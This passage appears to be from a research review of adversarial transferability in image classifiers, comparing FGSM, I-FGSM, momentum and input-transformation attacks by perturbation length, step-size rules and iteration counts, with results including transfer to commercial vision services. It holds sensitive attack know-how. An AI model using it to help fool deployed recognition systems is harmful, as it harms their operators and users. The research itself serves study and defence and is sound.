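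Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, made this idea precise with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. The players are the changed pixel values and the reward is the damage to the source model. The interaction I_ab is the contribution of value a when b has also changed, minus its contribution when b has not, averaged over the possible sets of other changes. For small perturbations,

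I_ab ≈ δₐ · H_ab · δ_b

where δₐ and δ_b are the two changes and H_ab is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both values. H_ab measures how fast the gradient at a grows as b increases. If the loss were linear, every H_ab would be zero and there would be no interactions.

Wang, Ren and colleagues compare m steps of size α along the gradient with a single step of size αm. They prove that the average interaction over all pairs of pixels is at least as large for the m steps. Unlike a single step, a many-step attack recomputes the gradient, so when changing one pixel makes changing another more useful, the next step changes the second pixel more.

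The effect appears even with two pixels, for example when the loss rises by δₐ + 0.5δ_b + 0.5δₐδ_b. The gradient at the start is (1, 0.5), so one step of size 1 gives the perturbation (1, 0.5) and an interaction of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two steps of size 0.5 go first to (0.5, 0.25), where the gradient is (1.125, 0.75), and then to (1.0625, 0.625), where the interaction is 0.332. Some of that increase comes from the greater length of the perturbation, but scaling it down to the L2 length of the single step still leaves an interaction of 0.273.

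Doubling every change quadruples every interaction, so perturbation length matters a great deal in such comparisons. The 2020 theorem uses equal total step size, which matches the lengths only roughly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended the theorem to infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Their version holds if the two attacks have the same total step size or the same L2 norm.

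They also derived how taking many steps changes the perturbation. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the loss has curvature λ. A single step of size β moves the image in that direction by β times the gradient's component there. Many steps with the same total size move it by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ times that component, which is 72 per cent farther than the single step if βλ = 1 and 37 per cent less far if βλ = −1. Many steps therefore put more of the perturbation into the directions where the loss curves upward most.

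Neither theorem strictly covers I-FGSM, because both treat the loss as roughly quadratic over the whole perturbation and leave out the sign function and the clipping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a tiny sign step approximates a gradient step, but even a tiny sign step moves every pixel value by the same amount, unlike a gradient step.

The matching rule is a bigger obstacle, because FGSM and I-FGSM don't produce perturbations of equal length. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) put PGD's typical RMSD at about 7 when ε = 16, while FGSM's is close to 16. The difference in length alone would make FGSM's interactions about five times as large ((16/7)² ≈ 5.2). An ordinary I-FGSM image could therefore have smaller interactions than an FGSM image and still transfer worse.

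The experiments support the link between interactions and transfer better than the link between steps and interactions. Wang, Ren and colleagues computed perturbations of the same L2 length on two ResNets and two DenseNets, then tested them on networks of the other family. They measured interactions between the squares of a 16 × 16 grid because using single pixels would take far too long. For every pair of networks, perturbations with larger interactions on the source did less damage to the target. But these runs varied the penalty on perturbation size, not the number of steps. A separate measurement on two networks confirmed that many steps tend to give larger interactions than one step of the same magnitude.

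They also measured two attacks that transfer better than PGD. The variance-reduced attack (VR) averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and the skip gradient method (SGM) gives more weight to the gradient that passes through a network's shortcut connections. The table lists the average interactions and the mean transfer success rate over six or seven undefended targets, at ε = 16 with up to 100 steps.

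| Source | Interaction: PGD | VR | SGM | Transfer: PGD | VR | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | 0.097 | −0.012 | 43.7% | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.270 | 0.037 | 39.3% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.395 | 52.8% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.137 | 0.308 | 51.3% | 80.1% | 79.3% |

For each source, the attacks with smaller interactions transfer far better than PGD. Between VR and SGM, the one with smaller interactions also transfers better, except from ResNet-152, where they transfer equally well. The link doesn't hold across sources. PGD's interactions are about twice as large on DenseNet-121 as on ResNet-34, yet it transfers better from DenseNet-121.

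Penalising interactions during the attack gives stronger evidence. With ResNet-34 as the source, the penalty raised PGD's mean transfer rate from 43.7 to 68.8 per cent under an L∞ budget and from 71.6 to 87.5 per cent under an L2 budget. The penalty might have helped under L∞ simply by lengthening the perturbation, but the L2 budget caps length equally with and without the penalty.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a reason why interactions should hurt transfer. Two networks may both classify a photograph as a cat but rank different labels second. If the source ranks "dog" second, the attack mostly pushes the image toward "dog", which has less effect on a network that ranks "horse" second. They prove, under further assumptions, that interactions are smaller when the source spreads its scores more evenly over the wrong labels. They assume that the second-ranked labels differ, based on general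 experience with such networks.

### Shorter perturbations

The difference in perturbation length that complicates the interaction theorem may explain much of the lost transfer. At the same reported budget of ε = 16, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16, while I-FGSM can move a value less because steps in opposite directions cancel. With ten steps of 1.6, a value pushed up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 from its original.

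Momentum makes the signs agree more often from one iteration to the next. Chen, Tao and colleagues found an RMSD of around 12 for the momentum versions of PGD, compared with 7 for PGD. The momentum perturbations are thus about 70 per cent longer than PGD's, while FGSM's are about 130 per cent longer than PGD's. Dong and colleagues had already mentioned L2 length as a possible reason for momentum's success, and Chen, Tao and colleagues proposed it as the reason FGSM transfers better than PGD.

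They tested the idea with seven optimisers, including plain gradient ascent, momentum and Adam, on four source models and nine targets. When they stopped every attack at the same source loss, the optimisers that produced longer perturbations mostly transferred better. They then added a loss term that rewards length and again stopped at the same source loss. Transfer rose for every optimiser and every source. This is good evidence that length itself matters, because the source model was no more wrong than before.

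In a third test they stopped each attack when its RMSD reached 15. For a given source, nearly all the optimisers then transferred about equally well. But an RMSD of 15 under a limit of 16 leaves the attacks little room to differ, because most pixels must change by almost the full limit. The test also didn't compare iteration counts, so it doesn't show that one step and many steps transfer equally well at the same RMSD.

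*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on real computer-vision systems, also points to the length of the perturbation, measured by its L2 norm. The misclassification rate correlated strongly with the L2 norm but only at about 0.4 with the L∞ norm, and most of that weaker correlation arose because the two norms are themselves correlated.

Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, though. FGSM's perturbation has nearly the greatest RMSD that an L∞ budget allows, so no attack can transfer better than FGSM just by using a longer one. MI-FGSM easily beats FGSM with a shorter perturbation, and so does I-FGSM when it attacks three source models at once. Zhang, Benz and colleagues make the same argument about plain I-FGSM on a single source model in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022). They found that transfer rises with the L2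 norm of the perturbation, but that I-FGSM still overtakes FGSM after enough steps, which couldn't happen if only the norm mattered.

A rough calculation suggests that I-FGSM's direction is better than FGSM's. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, FGSM's transfer grew roughly in proportion to ε and averaged 28.6 per cent at ε = 16, so it should average about 12.5 per cent if the perturbation is cut to an RMSD of 7. I-FGSM averaged 24.2 per cent in the same experiments, probably at about that RMSD. The RMSD comes from a partly different set of networks and the proportionality is only approximate, but the gap is nearly twofold.

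The exponential schedule fits this estimate. If the signs after the first step were random, its RMSD would be about 11, compared with 7 for plain I-FGSM. Its perturbation has FGSM's signs and is longer than I-FGSM's, but it gained only 1.7 points in the 2024 test. At equal RMSD, Liu and colleagues' hundred-step attack transferred better than FGSM by 6 points, which also supports the estimate.

On this reading, extra steps improve the perturbation's direction but shorten it, and when α = ε/T, the shortening hurts transfer more than the better direction helps. This is nearly the opposite of the drift explanation, and it would mean that overfitting accounts for less of the lost transfer.

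Defended targets fit this explanation less well. Under Dong and colleagues' L2 budget, one step and ten steps performed equally well on undefended networks, but one step was still 11 points better on defended ones. However, an L2 budget only caps the perturbation's length, and ten steps of ε/10 add up to less than ε if they change direction. To separate the effect of length from that of direction, an experiment would have to match the RMSD at every iteration count.

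### When the source model is confidently wrong

An attack might also stall because its gradient shrinks once it has succeeded. This is a problem for targeted attacks, but the cross-entropy loss makes it an unlikely cause of stalling in untargeted ones.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues explain that the gradient of the untargeted loss with respect to the logits is p_i for every wrong label i and p_y − 1 for the true label y, where p_i is the source model's probability for label i. The absolute values of these entries add up to 2(1 − p_y). This total is 0.2 when the true label's probability is 0.9 and 1.98 when it is 0.01, so the signal grows as the source model becomes more wrong. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for its chosen label. Its total is 2(1 − p), where p is that label's probability, and it shrinks to zero as the attack succeeds.

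In an untargeted attack, the gradient is smallest at the start, when the source model is confident in the correct label. That would hurt FGSM more than I-FGSM, because FGSM uses only that first gradient. The gradient's size also doesn't affect a sign step unless the entries become so small that rounding errors determine their signs.

The gradient's direction can saturate in an untargeted attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues give an example with three labels. If the true label has a probability of 0.64 and the others have 0.29 and 0.07, the logit gradient is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), which raises both wrong labels, the runner-up more strongly. Once the attack has brought the probabilities to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the gradient is (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01), and almost all of the upward push goes to the label that already has the highest probability.

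From then on, an untargeted attack behaves much like one aimed at a single label. In the experiments of 2016 and 2017, aiming at a label lowered transfer, and did so more when the attack took many steps. This saturation could therefore contribute to the decline, though that is only an inference from those experiments.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues propose relative cross-entropy, a loss that avoids the problem by subtracting the average cross-entropy over all K labels from the usual loss. Its logit gradient is 1/K for every wrong label and 1/K − 1 for the true one, whatever the probabilities are. The attack therefore keeps pushing the true label's logit down and all the others up equally.

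They judge attacks by how far the true label falls in the target model's ranking, which is stricter than checking whether it loses first place. With ordinary cross-entropy and ResNet-50 as the source, 20 steps of size 1 moved the true label to an average rank of only about 15 out of 1,000, and steps of size 4 moved it to around 40. The new loss pushed the label down further on both the source and target models.

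By this measure, attacks that are stronger on the source also transfer better, contrary to the inverse relationship Kurakin and colleagues suspected. But finding a loss that pushes the true label further down the ranking doesn't explain why I-FGSM's ordinary transfer rate falls as T grows. Saturation would be a more plausible explanation if replacing the loss removed that fall without changing the perturbation's length.

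### How the step-size rule changes the curve

Zhang, Benz and colleagues also concluded that I-FGSM transfers badly because it takes too few steps, not too many. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments. With α fixed, they found that I-FGSM's transfer from ResNet-50 rises with the number of steps T and then levels off. At a fixed T, a larger α also helped, especially when T was small.

Dong et al. and Zhang, Liu et al. both saw transfer fall as the number of iterations T increased, but they set the step size to α = ε/T, so each step shrank as T grew. With a fixed α, a pixel value can keep moving until clipping stops it.

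One rule can lengthen the perturbation while the other shortens it, even if the gradient behaves the same way under both. The table gives the RMSD for ε = 16 if every gradient sign were an independent coin toss.

| Step-size rule | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ε/T | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| α = 1.6 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| α = 16 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

At ten steps, the first two rules are the same attack. By 50 steps, the fixed step size produces a perturbation four times as long as the other rule does. Real gradient signs agree more often than coin tosses do, so the table indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size. If perturbation length affects transfer, the transfer curve can fall under one rule and rise under the other without contradiction.

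Small changes to the step size can also alter the effective budget. Zhang, Yao and Wang scaled α from 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/T and found that several momentum attacks improved with larger steps. At a factor of 0.8, no pixel value can move farther than 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, so part of the improvement may come from a larger perturbation. But PI-FGSM, which passes the clipped part of a perturbation on to neighbouring pixels, did worse when the steps became too large.

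In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked Inception v3 at ε = 16 with an MI-FGSM variant that also randomly resizes the image and smooths the gradient. They ran it for 50 steps with ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16. On three undefended targets, the success rate of these runs averaged 6.9 percentage points higher than with ten steps.

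The best step size depended on the target network. Large steps converged faster and transferred better to the undefended networks, while small steps transferred better to three adversarially trained ones. Xie, Wang and colleagues suggest that a coarse search finds points that also fool the undefended networks because their loss surfaces are much like the source's, and that the adversarially trained networks resemble the source less, so fooling them requires a finer search.

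Perturbation length may explain the result on undefended networks, since larger steps tend to leave more pixel values far from their originals. It doesn't explain the result on defended networks, where a longer perturbation should also have helped. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of step size on plain I-FGSM, because momentum makes most of the steps point in similar directions. Xie, Wang and colleagues chose 50 steps of size 1.6 to get a strong attack without excessive computing time.

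Attack settings also affect transfer to a commercial system. Zhang, Yao and Wang used VGG-16 to make 100 adversarial images with each of five attacks and sent them to Google's image-recognition service. With the usual settings, the attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time on average. Tuning each attack's settings, including its iteration count and momentum, raised this average by 11.6 percentage points. After tuning, I-FGSM used 2 steps and VMI-FGSM used 32.

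## 2020 to 2026: Longer runs show overfitting in some attacks and non-convergence in others

Most of the experiments behind the overfitting explanation stopped at 10 or 20 steps. In runs of 50, 100 and 500 steps, some attacks transfer less well after the first few steps, while others are still improving long after the usual 10.

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) found both patterns in one experiment. They ran plain I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 with ε = 4 and tested the images on eight networks, four of them ResNets or close relatives. They fixed the step size at 0.4, so a pixel value could reach the ε limit in ten steps and keep changing afterwards. Transfer to all eight targets rose until about 50 steps.

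LGV, the paper's own method, changes the source model at each step. It trains the ResNet-50 for ten more passes through the data at a high learning rate and saves 40 sets of weights while training. The attack then takes each gradient from a different set. Transfer to the ResNet family again peaked near 50 steps, but transfer to Inception v1 and v3 was already falling by then.

That decline began from a much higher success rate. At 50 steps, LGV fooled Inception v1 on 58.1 per cent of images, compared with 10.4 per cent for the single ResNet-50. All 40 sets of weights belong to a ResNet-50, so the later steps may exploit weaknesses that ResNets share but Inception networks lack. If so, whether an image has overfitted depends on the target model as well as the source model.

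Gubri and colleagues also ran I-FGSM with momentum for 50 steps. Under the L∞ budget, momentum raised the mean transfer rate over the eight targets from 23.1 to 28.3 per cent. Under an L2 budget, it lowered the mean from 29.4 to 26.3 per cent, and the rate fell on every target. An L2 budget caps the perturbation's length directly, so the reversal is consistent with the view that much of momentum's benefit comes from making the perturbation longer. The reversal could also have occurred because the momentum attack had passed its peak by 50 steps.

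### FGSM against commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, single-step attacks seem to transfer better than iterative ones. The study used nine attacks to make adversarial versions of 200 photographs and tested them on the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. FGSM and the one-step attack toward the least likely label tied for the highest misclassification rate. With ResNets as sources, FGSM's rate was 7 points higher than ten-step PGD's and 12 points higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. With VGG networks, its lead over PGD was 15 points. The paper's conference slides present the 12-point gap as a sign that strong attacks can transfer weakly, and suggest that the gradient at the original photograph is probably the most transferable information.

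The Carlini–Wagner comparison doesn't hold the size of the perturbation constant. That attack minimises the perturbation, and the researchers set its confidence parameter κ to zero. DeepFool and the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues also minimise it, and these three attacks had the lowest misclassification rates in the study from ResNet sources. FGSM used nearly all of its budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255).

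PGD and FGSM used the same ε, so comparing them is fairer. But their perturbations still differed in L2 length, and misclassification in this study closely followed L2 length.

A control experiment shows that an attack needs little gradient information at this budget. The researchers randomly moved each pixel value up or down by the full 0.1, redrawing the signs until the image fooled the source model or they reached 1,000 tries. The table compares the results with rough FGSM rates, obtained by adding the coefficients of the paper's regressions.

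| Service | Random signs | FGSM from a ResNet (estimate) | FGSM from VGG-16 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 31% | 45% |
| Amazon | 16.5% | 15% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 14% | 30% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 27% | 42% |

Random signs did better than FGSM from a ResNet on all four services, but worse than FGSM from VGG-16. The random images depended slightly on the source model, because the search stopped when an image fooled that model. Even so, much of the apparent transfer at ε = 25.5 probably comes from ordinary damage to the image.

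The scoring rule counted an image as misclassified if the service gave no acceptable label a confidence above 50 per cent for Google and Amazon, or 10 per cent for the other two. Noise that only lowered the service's confidence in the right answer could therefore count as a successful attack.

Another reason the study is weak evidence about iteration count is that it ran PGD only at ten steps. The paper describes ten as sufficient because the iterative attacks all reached the ε limit. But the L∞ distance equals ε as soon as one pixel value has changed by ε, and further steps may still change the rest of the image and how well it transfers.

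### Iteration curves for 18 attacks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) plotted transfer against iteration count for many attacks under the same conditions in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*. Zhao and colleagues later extended the study and revised it in 2025. The work covers 23 attacks at ε = 16 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of its convolutional networks label correctly.

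The attacks fall into five families:

- Three stabilise the gradient with momentum.
- Five apply random changes to the input before computing the gradient.
- Five try to disrupt the features in a network's intermediate layers.
- Five modify the source model.
- Five train a separate network that outputs a perturbation in one pass.

The attacks in the last family have no iteration count. For the other 18, the researchers plotted curves of up to 100 steps.

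The three momentum attacks reached their best transfer within ten steps, and more steps left it unchanged or reduced it. The main curves use Inception v3 as the source model, and three other source models gave the same pattern. Transfer also declined against ViT and PubDef, a defended network trained on adversarial images from 24 public models.

The Nesterov momentum attack of Lin and colleagues looks ahead along all its accumulated gradients, while a variant called PI uses only the latest one. The Nesterov attack transfers better in the early iterations, but PI soon overtakes it. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of past gradients used for looking ahead from 1 to 100, and transfer dropped more when the attack used more of them. This experiment is unusually informative because altering one part of the attack changed the size of the drop.

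Zhao and colleagues call the decline "overfitting" and present it as new, although Yin and colleagues had reported falling transfer for MI-FGSM in 2020. Their curves, like the earlier ones, don't plot the source model's loss, so they can't confirm overfitting in the strict sense.

The other three iterative families had not converged after ten steps, so a comparison at T = 10 measures the momentum attacks near their peak and the others while they are still improving. Zhao and colleagues therefore used 10 steps for the momentum attacks and 50 for the rest in their main comparison. Not every attack beats the PGD baseline after a longer run. One that pushes an image's features toward those of another image fooled DenseNet-121 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent for the baseline.

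The table gives results from that comparison, with ResNet-50 as the source model. The last column gives perturbation length, estimated from the published peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image distortion, using RMSD ≈ 255/10^(PSNR/20).

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | Approximate RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 10.0 |
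| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 14.6 |
| Nesterov momentum | 87.2% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 31.1% | 12.7 |
| PI | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% | 12.8 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 10.2 |
| Added noise (VT) | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 11.1 |

ViT mislabels 5.3 per cent of the photographs without any attack, so its rates are slightly inflated. Repeated runs on 1,000 images had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points.

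MI-FGSM leads PGD by 5 to 12 points here, whereas it led I-FGSM by an average of 28 points in the ten-step tests of Dong and colleagues. The PGD baseline is also much stronger than the baselines in some other work. It fools Inception v3 on 43.6 per cent of images, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten-step I-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, between the same two architectures at the same ε. The photographs and the trained networks differ, but the attacks are similar enough that such a wide gap makes it risky to use a baseline rate from another paper without its step size and iteration count.

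An attack can transfer better because its perturbation is longer or has a better direction, and the lengths help to separate the two. MI-FGSM's perturbation is about 45 per cent longer than PGD's, which could account for much of its advantage. Random resizing produces a perturbation almost exactly as long as PGD's, yet it raises transfer by 16 to 26 points, depending on the target, so its advantage must come from a better direction. The lengths are approximate because they are converted from published PSNR figures averaged over images, but a 2 per cent difference in length could hardly explain gains of that size.

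Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images per attack to Google's service. PGD succeeded on 55 per cent and MI-FGSM on 61 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain in samples that small. The regression in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* implies a rate of about 24 per cent for PGD on Google's service, despite the larger budget of 25.5. Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the service's top label as a success, while *Transfer Attacks Revisited* required every acceptable label to fall below the confidence threshold. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* also used weaker source models, because it trained or fine-tuned them on a subset of ImageNet with only ten labels.

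### Counting gradients instead of steps

Comparing attacks by number of steps can hide large differences in computation. An attack based on random input changes can make several altered copies of the image at every step and average their gradients. Zhao and colleagues chose 50 steps and five copies for these attacks, which requires 250 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM at ten steps.

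The ranking of attacks can depend on how many copies each one uses. In transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, the noise-based attack VT succeeded 68.62 per cent of the time with 20 copies, compared with 65.38 per cent for random resizing with one copy. With 20 copies, random resizing reached 76.46 per cent. More copies improved all five attacks in the family, but earlier papers had often compared new attacks that used several copies with older ones that used only one.

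Zhao and colleagues attribute the success of resizing to greater input diversity. They measured diversity by how much each random change affects the source model's highest logit, and obtained 0.23 for resizing, 0.0017 for shifting the image, 0.00039 for rescaling its brightness, 0.000091 for adding noise and −0.035 for mixing in another photograph. The highest and lowest scores match the transfer results, but the middle of the ranking does not. Brightness rescaling scores more than four times as high as noise, yet noise transfers better to all four targets in the main comparison.

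### Up to 500 steps

*Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2025) extended the curves to 500 steps. It added five kinds of random change to MI-FGSM and varied the strength of each. The changes were shifting the image, rotating it, shrinking it, adding noise, and shuffling blocks of it. The attacks used ε = 16 and α = ε/T, and averaged several gradients at each step.

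The table shows transfer from ResNet-50 to WideResNet-50, a wider network of the same family. Each figure is for the best strength at that iteration count.

| Random change | T = 2 | T = 500 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 76.0% | 88.5% | 12.5 points |
| Rotation | 69.7% | 97.4% | 27.7 points |
| Shifting | 68.7% | 98.0% | 29.3 points |
| Resizing | 68.1% | 90.3% | 22.2 points |

The attack with added noise led by more than 6 points after two steps but was last after 500, so a researcher who tested only short runs would have picked the attack that improved least with more steps.

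The curves rise even though α = ε/T shrinks each step from 8 at T = 2 to 0.032 at T = 500. If the sign of each step were random, the final perturbation at T = 500 would have an RMSD of only 0.7. Plain I-FGSM lost transfer under this rule, and the momentum attacks in Zhao and colleagues' curves stopped improving within ten steps. But with strong enough random changes to the input, an attack that uses both momentum and α = ε/T can still benefit from hundreds of steps.

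The strength of a given type of image change can affect whether more steps improve transfer. Liang and Pun attacked ViT-S/16, a small transformer, and tested the resulting images on another transformer, XCiT-S. When the attack shrank each copy of the image by at most 10 per cent, the transfer rate was 57.0 per cent at 2 steps and 55.9 per cent at 500. When it could shrink copies by up to half, the rate rose from 59.9 to 71.2 per cent over the same range of steps.

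The mild version's 1.1-point drop is too small to establish overfitting on 1,000 photographs, even averaged over two random seeds. But the mild version gained nothing from the extra steps, while the strong version gained 11 points. Two versions of an attack can therefore perform almost equally well in a short run and very differently in a long one, and "non-converged" describes an attack with particular settings better than a whole family of attacks.

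### Why strong random changes need more steps

Classifying a randomly changed image is equivalent to classifying the original with a slightly different model. For example, a rotation followed by the source model forms a new classifier. An attack that averages gradients over many random rotations therefore attacks many related classifiers at once. This idea predates the 2025 paper, and Liang and Pun use it to explain why the best strength for the random change depends on the iteration count.

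They measure how far such a classifier is from the source with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the source gives label i a probability pᵢ for the original photograph and qᵢ for the changed one, the divergence is

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. With two labels, if a rotation lowers the first label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, it is about 0.23. Stronger changes generally give larger values.

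The Concentric Decay Model is a proposed explanation for why transfer rises and then falls as the random change gets stronger. It assumes that classifiers resembling real trained networks are common near the source and become rarer farther away. A stronger change lets the attack reach farther from the source. With a weak change, the attack covers only a few close neighbours of the source and overfits to them. A stronger change adds a larger number of realistic classifiers, including some that behave more like the target. If the change is too strong, most of the added classifiers are unlike any real network, and their gradients act as noise.

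The number of steps matters because one perturbation has to fool all the classifiers within reach. A few steps are enough to exploit what a small, similar group has in common. A strong change brings in a larger, more varied group that takes more steps to fool, so it performs poorly at first and better later. The best strength therefore usually rises with the number of steps, T.

The explanation fits the curves, but Liang and Pun didn't test its central assumption directly. They estimated the divergence on 50 photographs, but not how many realistic classifiers lie at each distance. Distance from the source also doesn't seem to explain the results by itself. If it did, adding noise and shifting the image should work about equally well, each at its best strength, but noise was 9.5 points behind after 500 steps on WideResNet-50. Classifiers at the same distance evidently aren't equally useful,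 and shifting may produce more realistic ones than noise does.

A simpler explanation, variation between gradients, would also predict that stronger random changes need more steps. Stronger changes make individual gradients vary more, and averaging over many samples cancels some of that variation. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of gradients, so extra steps add samples. If this is the main reason, more copies per step should partly replace more steps. Zhao and colleagues found that extra copies help every attack of this type, which is consistent with this explanation, but a proper test would hold the total number of gradients constant and vary the split between copies and steps.

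### Re-tuning at each iteration count

Liang and Pun next asked how much published attacks gain if one adjusts their strength to the source model and the iteration count. They re-tuned four attacks:

- Admix mixes part of another photograph into the image.
- SSIM adds noise to the image's frequency components.
- STM changes the image's visual style.
- BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

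They chose the settings using eight validation networks and then measured transfer to eight others. The table gives mean transfer from ResNet-50 to this second group.

| Attack | T = 10, published settings | T = 10, re-tuned | T = 100, published settings | T = 100, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 56.0% | 61.1% | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| SSIM | 72.9% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| STM | 76.7% | 75.0% | 82.2% | 80.8% |
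| BSR | 81.8% | 83.4% | 87.5% | 90.7% |

With the published settings, going from 10 to 100 steps raises transfer by 5 to 6 points for SSIM, STM and BSR but does not raise it for Admix. With ViT-S/16 as the source, Admix's transfer falls by 3.5 points over the same range. Re-tuning Admix's strength raises its transfer at both iteration counts, but extra steps still don't help, so a badly chosen strength isn't the only reason.

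For BSR on ResNet-50, the best maximum rotation followed the predicted trend: 20 degrees at 2 steps, 40 at 10 steps, and 60 at 50 and 100 steps. On ViT-S/16, the best values at the same step counts were 20, 20, 40 and 20 degrees, which show no clear trend. The other three attacks mostly worked best with stronger changes in longer runs.

Re-tuning had a smaller effect than the paper's largest gains suggest. Across both source networks, four attacks and iteration counts of 2, 10, 50 and 100, the new settings improved transfer to the test networks in 20 of 32 cases and reduced it in 9. The mean gain was 0.9 points. For three of the four attacks on ResNet-50, running the published settings for 100 iterations instead of 10 improved transfer more than re-tuning them at 10 iterations.

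Some results got worse because the choice of settings can overfit to the validation networks, much as an image can overfit to its source. With ResNet-50 as the source, STM's new settings did at least as well as the published ones on the validation networks at every iteration count, but did worse on the test networks at 10, 50 and 100 steps. Choosing when to stop carries the same risk. Zhao and colleagues advise stopping momentum attacks early, but an attacker who can't query the target has to use other networks to estimate when transfer peaks.

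Extra steps matter less against adversarially trained targets. Liang and Pun tested eight such networks at 10 and 100 steps, using the settings they had tuned for 100 steps in both cases, so only the iteration count differed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the extra steps raised the success rate of STM from 20.9 to 24.1 per cent, BSR from 17.2 to 18.4 and SSIM from 18.6 to 19.9, while Admix fell from 14.8 to 14.3. STM did better than BSR on these targets at both step counts, although BSR was the strongest attack on ordinary networks.

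Liang and Pun did this tuning with a grid search, but also proposed a faster method that relies on transfer rising and then falling as strength increases. It tests the weakest and strongest settings, keeps the half of the range that includes the better one, and repeats. This can discard the best setting even if the curve has a single peak. For example, if transfer is 50 per cent at strength 0, peaks at 80 per cent at 0.4 and falls to 60 per cent at 1, the method keeps the range from 0.5 to 1 and loses the peak. Comparing two settings inside the range would avoid this.

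Short runs sometimes rank attacks the same way long runs do. With their published settings, BSR transferred best, followed by STM, SSIM and Admix, at 2, 10, 50 and 100 steps from both ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16. The gaps between them did change. From ResNet-50, BSR's lead over Admix grew from 16 points at 2 steps to 26 at 10 and 32 at 100.

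## 2018 to 2026: Transfer as a function of the budget

A transfer rate measured at a single perturbation budget ε is one point on a curve of transfer rate against budget. At ε = 0, the transfer rate equals the target model's ordinary error rate, and at a large enough budget almost any attack fools almost any target. Two attacks can therefore differ only at budgets in between, and the size of the difference depends on which budget the researchers used.

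Suppose, as in the linear account, that each image has one threshold budget above which it fools the target. In the invented example below, attack A's thresholds have a median of 8, and about two-thirds lie within a factor of two of the median. Attack B needs half as much budget as A on every image.

| Budget ε | Attack A (invented) | Attack B (invented) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
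| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 points |
| 4 | 16% | 50% | 34 points |
| 8 | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 16 | 84% | 98% | 14 points |
| 32 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

In every row, B matches A's success rate with half the budget. Yet a comparison only at 32 would show the attacks as equal, and one only at 8 would show a huge improvement. The ratio of budgets needed for the same success rate is a steadier measure here.

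Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a reason to expect ratios of this kind. If the target's loss is roughly linear, an L2 perturbation along the source's gradient increases that loss by cos θ times as much as a white-box perturbation of the same size, whatever the budget, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A source model with twice the cosine therefore needs half the budget, as B does, to increase the loss by the same amount. The effect on the success rate still depends on how many images are near their thresholds.

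### Spending the whole budget

Researchers can measure an attack's strength by the smallest change that fools the source model or by how much a fixed budget increases that model's error. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack looked for the smallest change. Demontis and colleagues instead fix the budget ε and search within it for the image that the source model misclassifies most confidently. They chose this approach because confident errors had transferred better in earlier work, but they illustrate it with a diagram rather than an experiment. The most direct evidence for it is still the 2013 test in which making minimal perturbations two-thirds larger raised one transfer rate from 6 to 96 per cent.

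Their own experiments with images used the MNIST digits 8 and 9, with L2 budgets of up to 5 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each image has 784 values, so budgets of 1, 2 and 5 correspond to an RMSD of about 9, 18 and 46 on the 0–255 scale. They trained source and target models on separate sets of digits and repeated everything ten times. The attack searches for the best length for each step and stops when the loss no longer rises, usually after about a hundred steps, so neither the step size nor the iteration count is fixed. This makes results at different budgets easier to compare than in most work on ImageNet, where an attack with a fixed iteration count may converge at ε = 4 but stop too early at ε = 16.

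Each type of classifier had a simple version, trained with strong penalties against complicated solutions, and a complex one. The simple versions were better source models on average, and the difference was clearest at the middle budget of 2. This matches the invented curves above, though three budgets are too few to trace a curve.

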